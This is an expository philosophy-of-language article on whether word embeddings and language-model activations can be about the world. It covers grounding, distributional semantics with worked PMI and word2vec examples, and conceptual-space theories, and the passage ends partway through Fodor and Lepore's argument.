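# Vector-space theories of meaning and whether neural embeddings can be about the world

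## Embeddings, content and the grounding question

A vector-space theory of meaning treats the meaning of a word as a position in a mathematical space. Each word gets a list of numbers, called a vector, and words with similar meanings get vectors near one another. The idea goes back to linguistics and psychology in the 1950s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now apply it by turning all text into vectors and doing all their computing on those. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about what such vectors mean, if they mean anything. The vector a model uses for "Paris" is clearly related to the word, but it is harder to settle whether it is also related to the city.

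### From text to vectors

Before a language model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers often build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington's lecture slides *Tokenization* (2026) describe as starting from single characters and repeatedly joining the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. As a result, common words end up whole while rare ones stay in pieces. English dominates the training text, so English tokens mostly match words, but Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), shows a twelve-word German title by Einstein breaking into 27 tokens. "Paris" is frequent enough that it will normally be a single token, but the name of a small village may have no vector of its own, so the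 model has to build a representation from the vectors of its fragments.

The model holds a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The row for "Paris" is its embedding, the vector, or list of numbers, that the network uses to represent it. In an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, each row has 4,096 numbers, according to *Tokenizers*, a chapter of university course notes. Training sets these numbers, and a person can rarely interpret a single one. The information is in a vector's position relative to the others.

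Researchers measure this in two main ways. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine similarity, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard measure in an earlier draft of the textbook, compares only the directions of two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

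Straight-line distance and cosine similarity can disagree. Jurafsky and Martin build simple word vectors by counting how often other words occur near a given word in Wikipedia. For the neighbours "computer", "data" and "pie", the word "digital" has the counts (1670, 1683, 5), "information" has (3325, 3982, 5) and "cherry" has (2, 8, 442). By straight-line distance, "digital" is closer to "cherry" (about 2,400) than to "information" (about 2,830), only because the counts for "information" are so large. Cosine similarity removes the effect of size, giving 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "digital" and "cherry". Here it measures how similarly the words are used. "Paris" and "London" can score high because people write similar things about them, but the score does not show which city either word names.

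An embedding is the same wherever its token occurs. The table has one row for "Paris" whether the text is about the mayor of Paris or the Trojan prince Paris. Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that pass each token's vector through a stack of layers (12 to 96 or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin). In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes a weighted sum of information from the token and the tokens before it, and the network adds the result to the token's vector. The vector computed at a given layer for a particular input is called an activation. The activations for "Paris" in the two texts start from the same row and diverge as the layers add information from the preceding tokens.

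Because these models process text from left to right, only earlier words can have this effect. In "Paris, Texas", the network computes the activations at "Paris" without any information from "Texas", so any information that the text is about the American town has to appear at later tokens. "The vector for Paris" can therefore mean one row of the embedding table or any of many activations. If anything in the model is about the French capital, an activation is a better candidate than the row, because the row is the same for the city, the town and the prince.

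### What the two stages of training do

Pre-training produces most of this structure. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training algorithm compares that prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters, including the embedding table, to make the right token more probable. For example, a model will do better at continuing "The capital of France is" if it gives "Paris" a high probability. Meta repeated this process on more than 15 trillion tokens to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Jurafsky and Martin describe the outcome as knowledge of language, concepts and the world, and one of their examples is completing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. A sceptic can accept such examples and still ask whether the model has learned a fact about Virginia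 Woolf or a fact about sentences.

A pre-trained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation, so developers give it further training, called post-training. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes two stages. Developers first train the model on sample prompts and responses, and then on human rankings of responses, which favour qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. This change in the standard of success matters for the argument about meaning because a human judge may score an answer about Paris against the facts, whereas pre-training scores a prediction about Paris against a piece of text.

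### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as ink on a map, a pattern of firing in a brain, or an activation in a network. The content is what the representation means or is about, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. A street map and a spoken sentence can both have the content that the Louvre is north of the Seine, although one is ink and the other is sound. A vehicle also need not resemble what it represents, just as the word "Paris" does not resemble the city.

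Reference is the relation by which a representation picks out a particular thing. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the word "Paris", a map of Paris and someone's wish to visit Paris all connect to the same city, perhaps by different means. They call whatever makes such a connection referential grounding, and distinguish it from several other things that researchers call "grounding".

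A state with content can misrepresent. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke cannot misrepresent fire. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges can misrepresent, as they do when they respond to a missing edge in the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which people see the outline of a triangle that nobody has drawn. A theory of content has to explain why this response is an error, which is difficult. Millière and Buckner use the stock example of a frog with a neural state that flies usually trigger and bees occasionally trigger. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. On many current theories, the state's history gives it the function of detecting flies, so it is in error when a bee triggers it.

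A good way to determine what a language model's state is about is to ask what would make it wrong. Suppose much of the training text repeats a popular falsehood about Paris. A model that continues a similar text with the same falsehood has predicted correctly. The activation behind that prediction is accurate if it is about what people write, but false if it is about the city.

### Internal states, outputs and understanding

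Some things have meaning only because someone interprets them. If ants crossing sand happen to trace the letters of "Paris", a passer-by may read the name of a city, but the marks have no meaning apart from that reading. A state has intrinsic meaning if its meaning does not depend on an outside interpreter. On almost any view, the passer-by's own thought of Paris has intrinsic meaning.

Whether a chatbot's sentences are about the world is a separate question from whether its activations are. When a chatbot prints "Paris is the capital of France", it prints English words, which have public meanings. Someone could hold that the sentence is about Paris for that reason alone, whatever happens inside the machine. No community has a convention for what a list of 4,096 numbers means, so if an activation has content, something other than convention must give it that content. Coelho Mollo and Millière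 start with the internal states: if some of them are about the world and help to cause an output, then that output is about the world too.

Neither claim is about understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave open whether language models understand anything or have any conception of truth. In a 2026 blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind or being conscious. Similarly, many theorists credit the edge-detecting cell with content, though nobody thinks it understands edges.

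### The learner with only a dictionary

The modern debate was shaped by a problem about an older kind of AI. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself. He defined a symbol system as a set of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes. Explicit rules combine the tokens purely according to their shapes, and people can systematically interpret them as standing for things. For example, a program might contain the tokens PARIS and FRANCE and a rule for drawing conclusions about capitals. If a programmer replaces every PARIS with X47, the program runs exactly as before.

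Harnad started from the Chinese Room, John Searle's 1980 thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. Searle used it to argue against the claim that a computer running the right program would understand. Harnad asked the narrower question of where the meaning of the symbols could come from, if not from the people who read them.

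Harnad's own illustration has an easier and a harder version. In the easier one, a person must learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up the characters for "Paris" and finds those for "capital" and "France", looks up "France" and finds more characters, and eventually arrives back at "Paris". Harnad called this a merry-go-round. He considered the task difficult but not hopeless, because people who decipher ancient scripts manage something close to it by drawing on a first language and on experience of the world. In the harder version, the learner has neither and must acquire Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary. Harnad thought this was impossible, and closer to the position of a purely symbolic program.

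Defenders of symbolic AI usually answered that symbols have meaning if they are connected to the world in the right way. Harnad replied that this answer assumes what it should explain, because working out which things each symbol picks out is nearly the whole problem of cognition. He proposed tying the most basic symbols to sensory representations of categories such as "horse", and suggested that neural networks, which he did not regard as symbol systems, could learn the categories.

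### The problem restated for vectors

A language model trained only on text is in the position of the dictionary learner. "Paris" enters as a token, the table supplies an embedding, the layers compute activations, and the last layer yields probabilities for further tokens. Pre-training checks those probabilities only against more text, never against the city itself. Many current models also process images, but images also reach the network as numbers, so it is not obvious that adding them breaks the circle.

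Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. In their blog post, they ask whether the vectors of such a model are ever about dogs, uranium, elections or rainstorms. In the journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they argue that a model's internal states and outputs can be about reality outside language, independently of the meaning that human interpreters project onto them. Cojocariu (2026) maintains in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that the problem remains unsolved.

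Part of the disagreement may come from the word "intrinsic". For Harnad, the words in a printed book have no intrinsic meaning, because they get their meaning from people's heads. Coelho Mollo and Millière count people's utterances as intrinsically meaningful, even though those utterances get their meaning from the speakers' beliefs and intentions. They ask whether a state has meaning without an outside reader, regardless of where the meaning came from. A language model can pass this test more easily, because its vector for "Paris" could qualify even if it owed all its meaning to the people who wrote the training text. Someone who uses "intrinsic" as Harnad does could agree about all the facts and still call that meaning borrowed.

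The new problem also differs from the old one in that learned vectors, unlike Harnad's symbols, are not arbitrary. A vector can be an arbitrary label, as in the older practice of giving each word a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own place, which Krishna (2026) shows in a lecture at the University of Washington. "Hotel" and "motel" then have a cosine similarity of 0, the same as any other pair of words. The positions of learned embeddings depend on how people use the words, so "hotel" lands near "motel".

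This difference probably doesn't solve anything by itself. The individual numbers are still arbitrary, because an engineer could rotate the whole space, adjust the rest of the network to match, and get the same predictions from entirely different numbers. Use fixes only the arrangement, and a dictionary's arrangement isn't arbitrary either, since it links Paris to related words such as France. Harnad himself did not think that being non-arbitrary was enough for meaning. His proposed system included internal copies of sensory input that preserve the shape of what a person sees, and he wrote that these copies no more mean their objects than the image in a camera does.

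Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on the Coelho Mollo and Millière blog post, called the distinction between symbols and vectors irrelevant because in both cases people supply the meaning by writing the training text, setting the targets and interpreting the outputs. He is probably right that switching to vectors does not answer Harnad. The rest of his objection depends on the claim that no causal relation amounts to understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière never say that one does. The arrangement of the vectors is still a starting point for an answer. People mention Paris and France together partly because of where Paris is, so vectors learned from their writing, unlike lists of zeros with a single 1, may be arranged in a way that mirrors part of the world.

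One possible answer to the problem is that the vectors have no content. They are steps in a calculation, and a person supplies the meaning when reading the result. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller took a similar position about outputs in 2020, arguing that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. A second answer is that the vectors represent only facts about text, such as that "Paris" is a singular noun or often occurs near "France". A third is that some vectors represent Paris the city, the kind of content that Coelho Mollo and Millière defend. Different vectors in the same model might call for different answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states may track features of the world that do not match any human concept.

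## How word use becomes geometry, and whether that geometry is meaning

The vectors for "hotel" and "motel" are close together because people use the two words in similar ways. Such vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Computer scientists usually credit the hypothesis to two linguists of the 1950s, one American and one British, who understood it quite differently.

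### Two versions of the hypothesis

The American linguist Zellig Harris wanted to describe a language purely by recording which of its elements occur together. He kept meaning out of his explanations but expected it to show up in the records. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) quotes his main statement of the idea, that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) describes one of his examples, in which "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in nearly all the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. Someone with enough text could therefore work out which pair is closer in meaning without knowing what an oculist is.

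The British linguist Firth (1957) wrote in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis* that "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", a line textbooks still quote. He was discussing the word "ass", and said that one of its meanings was its habit of appearing in phrases like "you silly ass". He called this habit collocation and treated it as one of several levels of meaning, which also included grammar, sound and the "context of situation", meaning the speakers, what they are doing, the objects around them and the effect of their words. He warned readers not to confuse collocation with context.

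A text corpus preserves a word's neighbours but loses most of the situation in which the word was used. From the words "you silly ass", nobody can tell whether the speaker was addressing a friend or a donkey. Training on text alone therefore fits Harris's programme much better than Firth's, and Brunila and LaViolette conclude that Harris's approach dominates the field even though Firth supplied its slogan.

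### Building vectors by counting

A corpus of six short sentences is enough to show the method:

*Enjoy hot tea. Enjoy cold tea. Enjoy hot soup. Enjoy cold soup. Enjoy Paris museums. Enjoy Paris parks.*

Take "hot", "cold" and "Paris" as the target words, and count every other word in the same sentence as a context. (With longer texts, researchers often count only the few words on either side.) This gives 12 pairs of a target and a context:

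| | enjoy | tea | soup | museums | parks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cold | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is already a word vector. "Hot" and "cold" have a cosine similarity of 1, while "hot" and "Paris" have a surprisingly high similarity of 0.67. The similarity between "hot" and "Paris" comes entirely from "enjoy", which appears in every sentence and so doesn't help distinguish the words. Words like "the" cause the same problem in real text.

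Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the share of all pairs that combine target w with context c, while P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain each of them. "Hot" with "enjoy" makes up 2 of the 12 pairs. "Hot" appears in 4 of the 12 and "enjoy" in 6, so the share expected by chance is 4/12 × 6/12 = 2/12. The ratio of the observed share to the expected share is 1, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is 0. "Hot" with "tea" makes up 1/12 of the pairs, and the expected share is 4/12 × 2/12 = 1/18, so the ratio is 1.5 and the PMI is 0.405. For "Paris" with "museums", the ratio is 3 and the PMI is 1.099.

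Pairs that never occur are awkward because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Researchers often replace every negative value with 0, which gives positive PMI. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, offer an intuition for this: people easily think of "snow" as going with "Canada", but find it much harder to come up with words that don't go with it, such as "desert". The toy vectors are now:

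| | enjoy | tea | soup | museums | parks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0 | 0 |
| cold | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

The cosine similarity of "hot" and "Paris" has dropped to 0, as it should. That of "hot" and "cold" is still 1.

The tables contain two kinds of relation, which Sahlgren takes from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. Words that occur together, such as "hot" and "tea", have a syntagmatic relation, which a single cell of the table measures. Words that can replace each other in the same surroundings, such as "hot" and "cold", have a paradigmatic relation, which is measured by comparing two rows. People who say that nearby vectors have similar meanings usually mean that the words can replace each other, which is true of many words that do not mean the same thing.

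### What word2vec learns

In 2013 a team at Google released word2vec, software that learns word vectors by prediction. In the version that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) describe in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, every word has one vector for its role as a target and another for its role as a context. Both start out random. The program goes through the text pair by pair, and for each real pair, such as "hot" with "tea", it also draws k context words at random, such as "museums". These are the negative samples. The program then adjusts the vectors to make the dot product w·c higher for the real pair and lower for the random ones. More exactly, it turns the dot product into a probability that the pair is real,

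σ(w·c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

and tries to maximise

log σ(w·c) + log σ(−w·c₁) + … + log σ(−w·c_k)

where c₁ to c_k are the negative samples. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 negative samples worked well for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones. Users normally keep the target vectors and throw the context vectors away.

This looks quite unlike filling in a table, but Levy and Goldberg showed that it aims at nearly the same numbers. Suppose k = 2 in the toy corpus. The program meets "hot" with "tea" as a real pair once. It draws 2 random contexts for each of the 4 pairs that contain "hot", and "tea" makes up 2/12 of all contexts, so it will meet the same pair as a fake 2 × 4 × 2/12 = 1.33 times on average. The best estimate of the probability that this pair is real is therefore 1 / (1 + 1.33), or 0.43. The function σ gives that value when w·c is the logarithm of real over fake,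 log(1/1.33) = −0.288. This equals 0.405 − 0.693, the PMI minus the logarithm of 2. In general, the optimum is

w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

The result assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its own best value. In practice they have a few hundred, while Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, so training has to compromise. It favours accuracy on frequent pairs. When Levy and Goldberg trained 500-dimensional vectors on English Wikipedia, the vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 29% with one negative sample and by 6% with fifteen. The formula also covers only pairs of a word and a context, so it doesn't show that training brings similar words together. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that it does, though it happens in practice.

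Even with those gaps, the result makes word2vec much less mysterious. The program is given only which words occur near which, and at its best it recovers a standard statistic of those co-occurrences. This doesn't yet settle what the vectors represent, which on some theories depends on what training selected them to do.

### Arithmetic with words

Word vectors became famous for a kind of algebra in which subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Mikolov and colleagues also report that "Madrid" − "Spain" + "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

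The PMI formula suggests why this can work. PMI(w, c) is the same as log P(c|w) − log P(c), where P(c|w) is the probability of finding c near w. When one word is subtracted from another, the terms that do not depend on the target word cancel, so at the optimum

(king − man) · c = log [ P(c|king) / P(c|man) ]

This number is large for a context like "throne" and near zero for one like "the". The sum lands on "queen" if the same ratios hold between "queen" and "woman", that is, if writing about queens differs from writing about women in the way writing about kings differs from writing about men. A pattern in the world may well cause this pattern in the text, but the algebra depends only on the text.

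The algebra is also less reliable than the famous examples suggest. In Mikolov and colleagues' tests with 300-number vectors, the best setting solved 61% of analogies, and the search excluded the three input words. Excluding them helps a good deal, because "king" − "man" + "woman" differs from "king" only by the difference between "woman" and "man". If that difference is small, the nearest word may be "king" itself. Adding two words gives mixed results too. "Czech" + "currency" lands nearest to "koruna", but "Russian" + "river" lands nearest to "Moscow", with "Volga River" second.

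In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) found stranger examples in vectors they trained on twentieth-century novels. In one, "coffee" − "gray" + "grey" gave "tea". The vectors had encoded something about Britain and America through a spelling convention. We could describe this as information about what the British drink or about what British novels contain, and the arithmetic fits both descriptions equally well.

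### When the vector depends on the context

Word2vec assigns one vector to "glass", whereas a transformer's activations at the word vary with the preceding text. Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, interprets the context-free vector as a word's standing meaning and the context-dependent one as its meaning on a particular occasion.

Grindrod and colleagues think that transformers are still distributional models at their core, because they start from vectors that reflect a word's distribution across a corpus. Mickus (2024), in *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis*, reaches a similar conclusion from the training task. Given a sentence such as "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM", a good model spreads its probability over the days of the week. Harris similarly grouped words by which could replace each other, but he treated membership in a group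 as all-or-nothing, while a language model allows degrees of membership.

The word2vec formula works because the program meets the same pairs over and over and can in effect count them. Most long passages, however, occur only once, so counting can't establish what usually follows them. A transformer has to generalise from passages that resemble the current one, and the PMI result doesn't show how it does so. It might use a more elaborate statistic about text or something closer to a model of the situation the text describes. Post-training takes the network further from the pure distribution of words in text, because it rewards answers that people prefer.

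### Three claims about distribution and meaning

The distributional hypothesis can mean any of three claims. The most modest is that a word's distribution is evidence of its meaning, as footprints are evidence of an animal. A causal claim is that exposure to distributions helps give speakers their grasp of meaning. The boldest is that a word's meaning is identical to its distribution, or to some summary of it. Success at predicting which words people find similar directly supports the evidence claim, but supports the other two much less. Four kinds of case help to distinguish the three claims.

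The toy corpus gave the antonyms "hot" and "cold" identical vectors. In real text their vectors differ somewhat, since people write about hot dogs and cold wars, but simple distributional models still cannot distinguish opposites from synonyms. This is a problem for cosine similarity more than for the evidence claim, because phrases like "neither hot nor cold" are evidence that the words are opposites. Sahlgren replies that similarity is a broad notion that covers both synonymy and antonymy, and that people judge it quickly and largely agree. A defender of the identity claim can add that opposites have similar but different distributions, and therefore related but different meanings. The causal claim looks incomplete, since touching a stove surely plays some part in how people learn "hot".

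**Synonyms.** "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" support the evidence claim. The causal claim is plausible too, since a reader who already knows about eye doctors can pick up "oculist" from a few sentences. But on the identity claim, any difference in use is a difference in meaning, so if one word is more formal, the two are not quite synonyms. Saussure accepted a similar consequence. He held that French "mouton" and English "sheep" differ in linguistic value, even though they can refer to the same animals, because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat.

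**Names.** The words that appear around "Paris" are good evidence of which city it names. The causal claim is also plausible for names, because most people know of many places only from what others have said or written. The identity claim fails unless the thing a name refers to is no part of the name's meaning. If people happened to write exactly the same things about two small towns, the towns' names would have the same distribution and, on the identity claim, the same meaning, although they name different towns.

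**Entailment.** Every cat is an animal, but not every animal is a cat. Cosine similarity cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. Some researchers proposed that a general word should occur in all the contexts of a more specific one. Emerson cites "mane" as a counterexample, since it is likely to occur near "lion" but not near "animal". Text does carry the information in other ways, for instance in phrases like "animals such as lions", and the best systems in the competitions Emerson reviews used such patterns alongside vectors. Today's language models draw these inferences easily, but they use a whole network to do so, so their success does not show that closeness between two word vectors amounts to entailment.

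### Do words refer, or only speakers?

The main defence of the identity claim is that the failures on names and entailment don't count against it. Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, distinguish what an expression means in general from what a speaker means by it on an occasion. "The red cat" can pick out a ginger cat or one painted red, and in the right setting "the red cat is chasing a mouse" could describe a red car driving behind a motorbike. Expression meaning is whatever stays the same across all these uses and gives the listener a starting point for interpreting them. They argue that "words don't refer, speakers do", and that truth and entailment likewise belong to what speakers mean on an occasion. Since no definition covers every use, they think the simplest proposal is that an expression's meaning is an abstraction over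 its uses, which is what a word vector provides.

This may rescue the identity claim, but it gives little support to the view that word vectors are about the world. Westera and Boleda say that the vector for "cat" models the word, not the animal. It captures how people use the word and that the word is a common noun, whereas the concept of a cat includes fur, four legs and meowing. So they don't expect word vectors to capture entailment, because being a cat entails being an animal, but being the word "cat" rules out being the word "animal". Their argument is about embeddings, however, and they leave room for later activations to be about things, since they describe networks that combine word embeddings with an image to work out which object a speaker means.

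The defence is weakest where it moves from word use to text. When Westera and Boleda explain what "cat" means, they mention that speakers have used it to refer to cats and to insult people. These are uses in Firth's wide sense, which includes the people and things involved, but a text corpus records only the words. Westera and Boleda allow for contexts that include images or sound, and they expect vectors to improve as the data come closer to a learner's experience. By their own standard, then, vectors from text alone abstract over only part of a word's use.

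Gastaldi (2021), in *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?*, avoids this gap by giving up the link between meaning and use. Researchers often justify word embeddings with the idea that meaning is use, but he thinks the way word2vec works fits structuralism better. Structuralism, which goes back to Saussure, treats a language as a system in which each sign has its value only through its differences from the others. Saussure compared this to chess, where a piece is a bishop because of how it moves compared with the other pieces. If linguistic meaning consists entirely of such differences, a large enough corpus may contain all of it. Sahlgren explicitly concludes that, given these assumptions, distributional representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning.

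That argument depends mostly on its assumptions. A structuralist does not explain how "sheep" comes to refer to sheep, and considers the question outside linguistics. Anyone who wants an answer will find the account incomplete, however good the vectors are.

### What a theory of meaning should deliver

Emerson starts with a more demanding goal, a theory that characterises the meaning of every utterance in a language. It would have to connect words to perception and action, and distinguish a concept from the things that fall under it. It would have to handle borderline cases, such as an object halfway between a cup and a bowl, and words like "school" that have several related senses. It would also have to represent when one term is more general than another, build the meanings of new sentences from their parts, and support truth and logical inference. Finally, it would have to account for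 how context affects meaning, since a small elephant is not a small animal.

Representing a word as a single point in a space leaves much of this out. For example, even if "cat" and a particular animal both had positions in the same space, those positions wouldn't determine how close the two must be for the animal to count as a cat. Emerson therefore prefers to represent a word as a region of space or as a classifier (a function that takes a thing and returns whether the word applies to it), and to combine these with a probabilistic logic.

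Westera and Boleda would reply that several items on this list are part of what speakers mean, not what words mean. Building better vectors can't settle this, because both sides agree on what word vectors do badly and the dispute is about whether a theory of word meaning should do it at all.

In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, the psychologists Lake and Murphy (2021) ask whether word vectors could be a psychological theory of word meaning. They accept that the models predict human similarity judgments fairly well, but argue that the models depend too heavily on patterns in text and too little on the goals, desires and beliefs that people express through words. In one example, Marjorie says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, then explains that Fred is her dog. Todd understands because he knows that dogs need food and company and have to go out. Lake and Murphy think that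 a word's meaning is a pointer to this sort of knowledge, and that perception and action connect the concept of a dog to real dogs.

A current language model can also explain why Marjorie has to go home, so the example no longer shows a gap in what text-trained systems can do. It still counts against the idea that a person's grasp of "dog" is a summary of the word's neighbours. Lake and Murphy accept that language shapes concepts, since a child may start to distinguish goats from cows only after hearing the word "goat". So the causal claim is partly right, because distributions may well contribute to what people know, along with experience of the things themselves.

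### When the corpus grows

The identity claim faces a further difficulty because distributions constantly change. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, a view called holism, then a change to one word can change the meanings of the rest. No two speakers have exactly the same history with a language, so it seems that no two could ever mean the same thing. Philosophers call this worry the instability objection.

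Grindrod and colleagues measured how bad the problem is. They built count vectors from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, then rebuilt them after adding a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words. Every listed cosine similarity for "know" changed slightly, with "understand" going from 0.95231 to 0.95284, but its nine nearest neighbours stayed in the same order. The closest neighbours of "glass" changed completely, from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table". Stein uses "glass" twice, and Hemingway's story, which is set in a café, uses it five times.

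A larger experiment gave similar results. It trained word2vec on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, and again after adding the 21 million words of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The vector for "can" hardly moved, but the vector for "atomism", which occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia, shifted noticeably. Training also starts from random numbers, so the coordinates would differ between runs even on the same text.

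Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word's meaning lies in its relations to its neighbours rather than in its exact position. These relations are fairly stable for common words and become more stable as the corpus grows. Communication then requires only that meanings be similar. When a critic asks how similar, they suggest that communication may succeed by degrees. Suppose you ask whether I like peas, I say yes, and you serve marrowfat peas, which I dislike. We meant slightly different things by "peas" all along, but only noticed when you served them.

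This is a good answer to the worry about communication, but it changes the identity claim. "These two words mean the same" becomes shorthand for "these two words are close enough for present purposes". Anyone who makes the claim also has to specify which corpus counts. Grindrod and colleagues say that "glass" means something different in the larger corpus. It is more natural to say that "glass" meant what it always had, and that a novel with two uses of it was a poor sample of English. On that description, the distribution is evidence about a meaning that is distinct from it.

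Reference shows more clearly how a word's position in the vector space differs from its meaning. The neighbours of "Paris" shift as people write more about the city, and two models trained on different texts will place the word at different distances from "London" or "fashion", but it still names the same city.

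## Meaning as position in a space: Churchland, Gärdenfors and their critics

The position of a word vector depends entirely on text, but a space of meanings can also be built from the responses of brains or artificial networks to things like light, sound and faces. In the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in such a space. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a related theory in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), starting from the qualities people perceive instead of from neurons. Both used colour as an example, and both theories seem better able than word counts to explain how a concept could be about something outside language.

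### Concepts as regions of neural activity

The state of a layer of n neurons at any moment is a vector of n activation values, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. In Churchland's theory, called state-space semantics, the content of the state depends on where the point lies. According to *The View from Vector Space* (Stein, 2014), Churchland comes close to identifying mental states with these patterns of activation.

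On the standard account of colour vision, cells in the visual system combine signals from the eye into three measures, roughly red against green, blue against yellow, and light against dark. Seeing a tomato therefore puts the system at a point with three coordinates. The point for a strawberry is close to the tomato's, while the point for a lime is far from both. The concept "red" is the region containing the points that red things produce, and a particular shade of red is a point in that region.

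Churchland describes the brain as a set of ladders. Sensory neurons are the bottom rung, and each rung passes its activity up to the next through connections that transform one space into another. As learning changes the connections, regions form in the higher spaces. The standard example is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to convert written letters into speech sounds. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, describes how Sejnowski and Rosenberg sorted the activation patterns of its middle layer by distance and found a broad division between vowels and consonants, although nobody had given the network those categories.

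It is less clear what the axes of the space are. In the colour example, each axis is both a type of cell and a recognisable quality, but in other cases the two don't match. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, discuss a drawing from one of Churchland's books that shows a space of faces with three axes, which stand for features such as the width of the nose. Churchland adds that the real space probably has at least twenty dimensions. Other drawings label the axes with neurons. These are different spaces, because a single neuron in a trained network rarely corresponds to a single feature such as nose width. If the axes are neurons, anatomy fixes the dimensions, and training determines which things in the world produce which positions. But something else has to determine which features the axes stand for if they are not neurons.

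### Concepts as convex regions

Gärdenfors starts from features he calls quality dimensions, the respects in which people find things more or less alike, such as temperature, weight and pitch. Dimensions that always occur together belong to the same domain. A surface can't have a hue without also having a brightness, for instance, so hue and brightness share a domain, along with saturation. Hues form a circle that runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Saturation is the distance from the circle's grey centre, and brightness is the height above or below the circle.

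A natural property, such as being red, is a convex region of a domain. A region is convex if every point between two of its points also belongs to it, so any shade between two reds is red. A word that covered red and green but none of the shades between them would not name a natural property. A richer concept such as "apple" combines regions from several domains, including colour, shape and taste, and context determines how much weight each domain gets.

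Convexity follows from a simple model of how people sort things. Suppose each colour word has a prototype, or best example, and people apply to each shade the word whose prototype is nearest. Write r for the prototype of red, o for that of orange and x for the shade. The shade counts as red and not orange when

|x − r|² < |x − o|²

Multiplying this out, |x|² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

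2x · (o − r) < |o|² − |r|²

The boundary is therefore a flat plane halfway between the two prototypes. Red is the region on the red prototype's side of every such plane, one for each rival colour, and any region bounded this way is convex. A learner who remembers one good example per word can classify every other shade.

Gärdenfors thinks some dimensions are probably innate, such as those of colour, while children learn others, and some vary with culture. Scientists add more, as Newton did when he separated mass from weight. Psychologists can recover dimensions from behaviour by asking people how similar items are and placing the items in a space so that the distances match the answers. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues mention in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* that Roger Shepard used this technique on ratings of pairs of colours and recovered the colour circle.

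That procedure finds the arrangement of the colours, but the psychologist already knows they are colours. Gärdenfors's dimensions have content from the start, because he introduces each as a dimension of something, such as hue. This makes his theory useful for describing how people's concepts relate to one another. But it also means the theory takes for granted how a dimension comes to be about colour, which is what is in doubt for a language model.

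### Fodor and Lepore's objections

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore began their attack on Churchland in a 1992 book on holism. They were responding to a hope that many philosophers shared, that a theory of meaning could manage with similarity of meaning and do without exact sameness. (Grindrod and colleagues relied on the same idea when they argued that people can communicate if their meanings are close enough.) The central argument goes roughly as follows:

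1. Two concepts are similar in content if they have similar positions in the same space.
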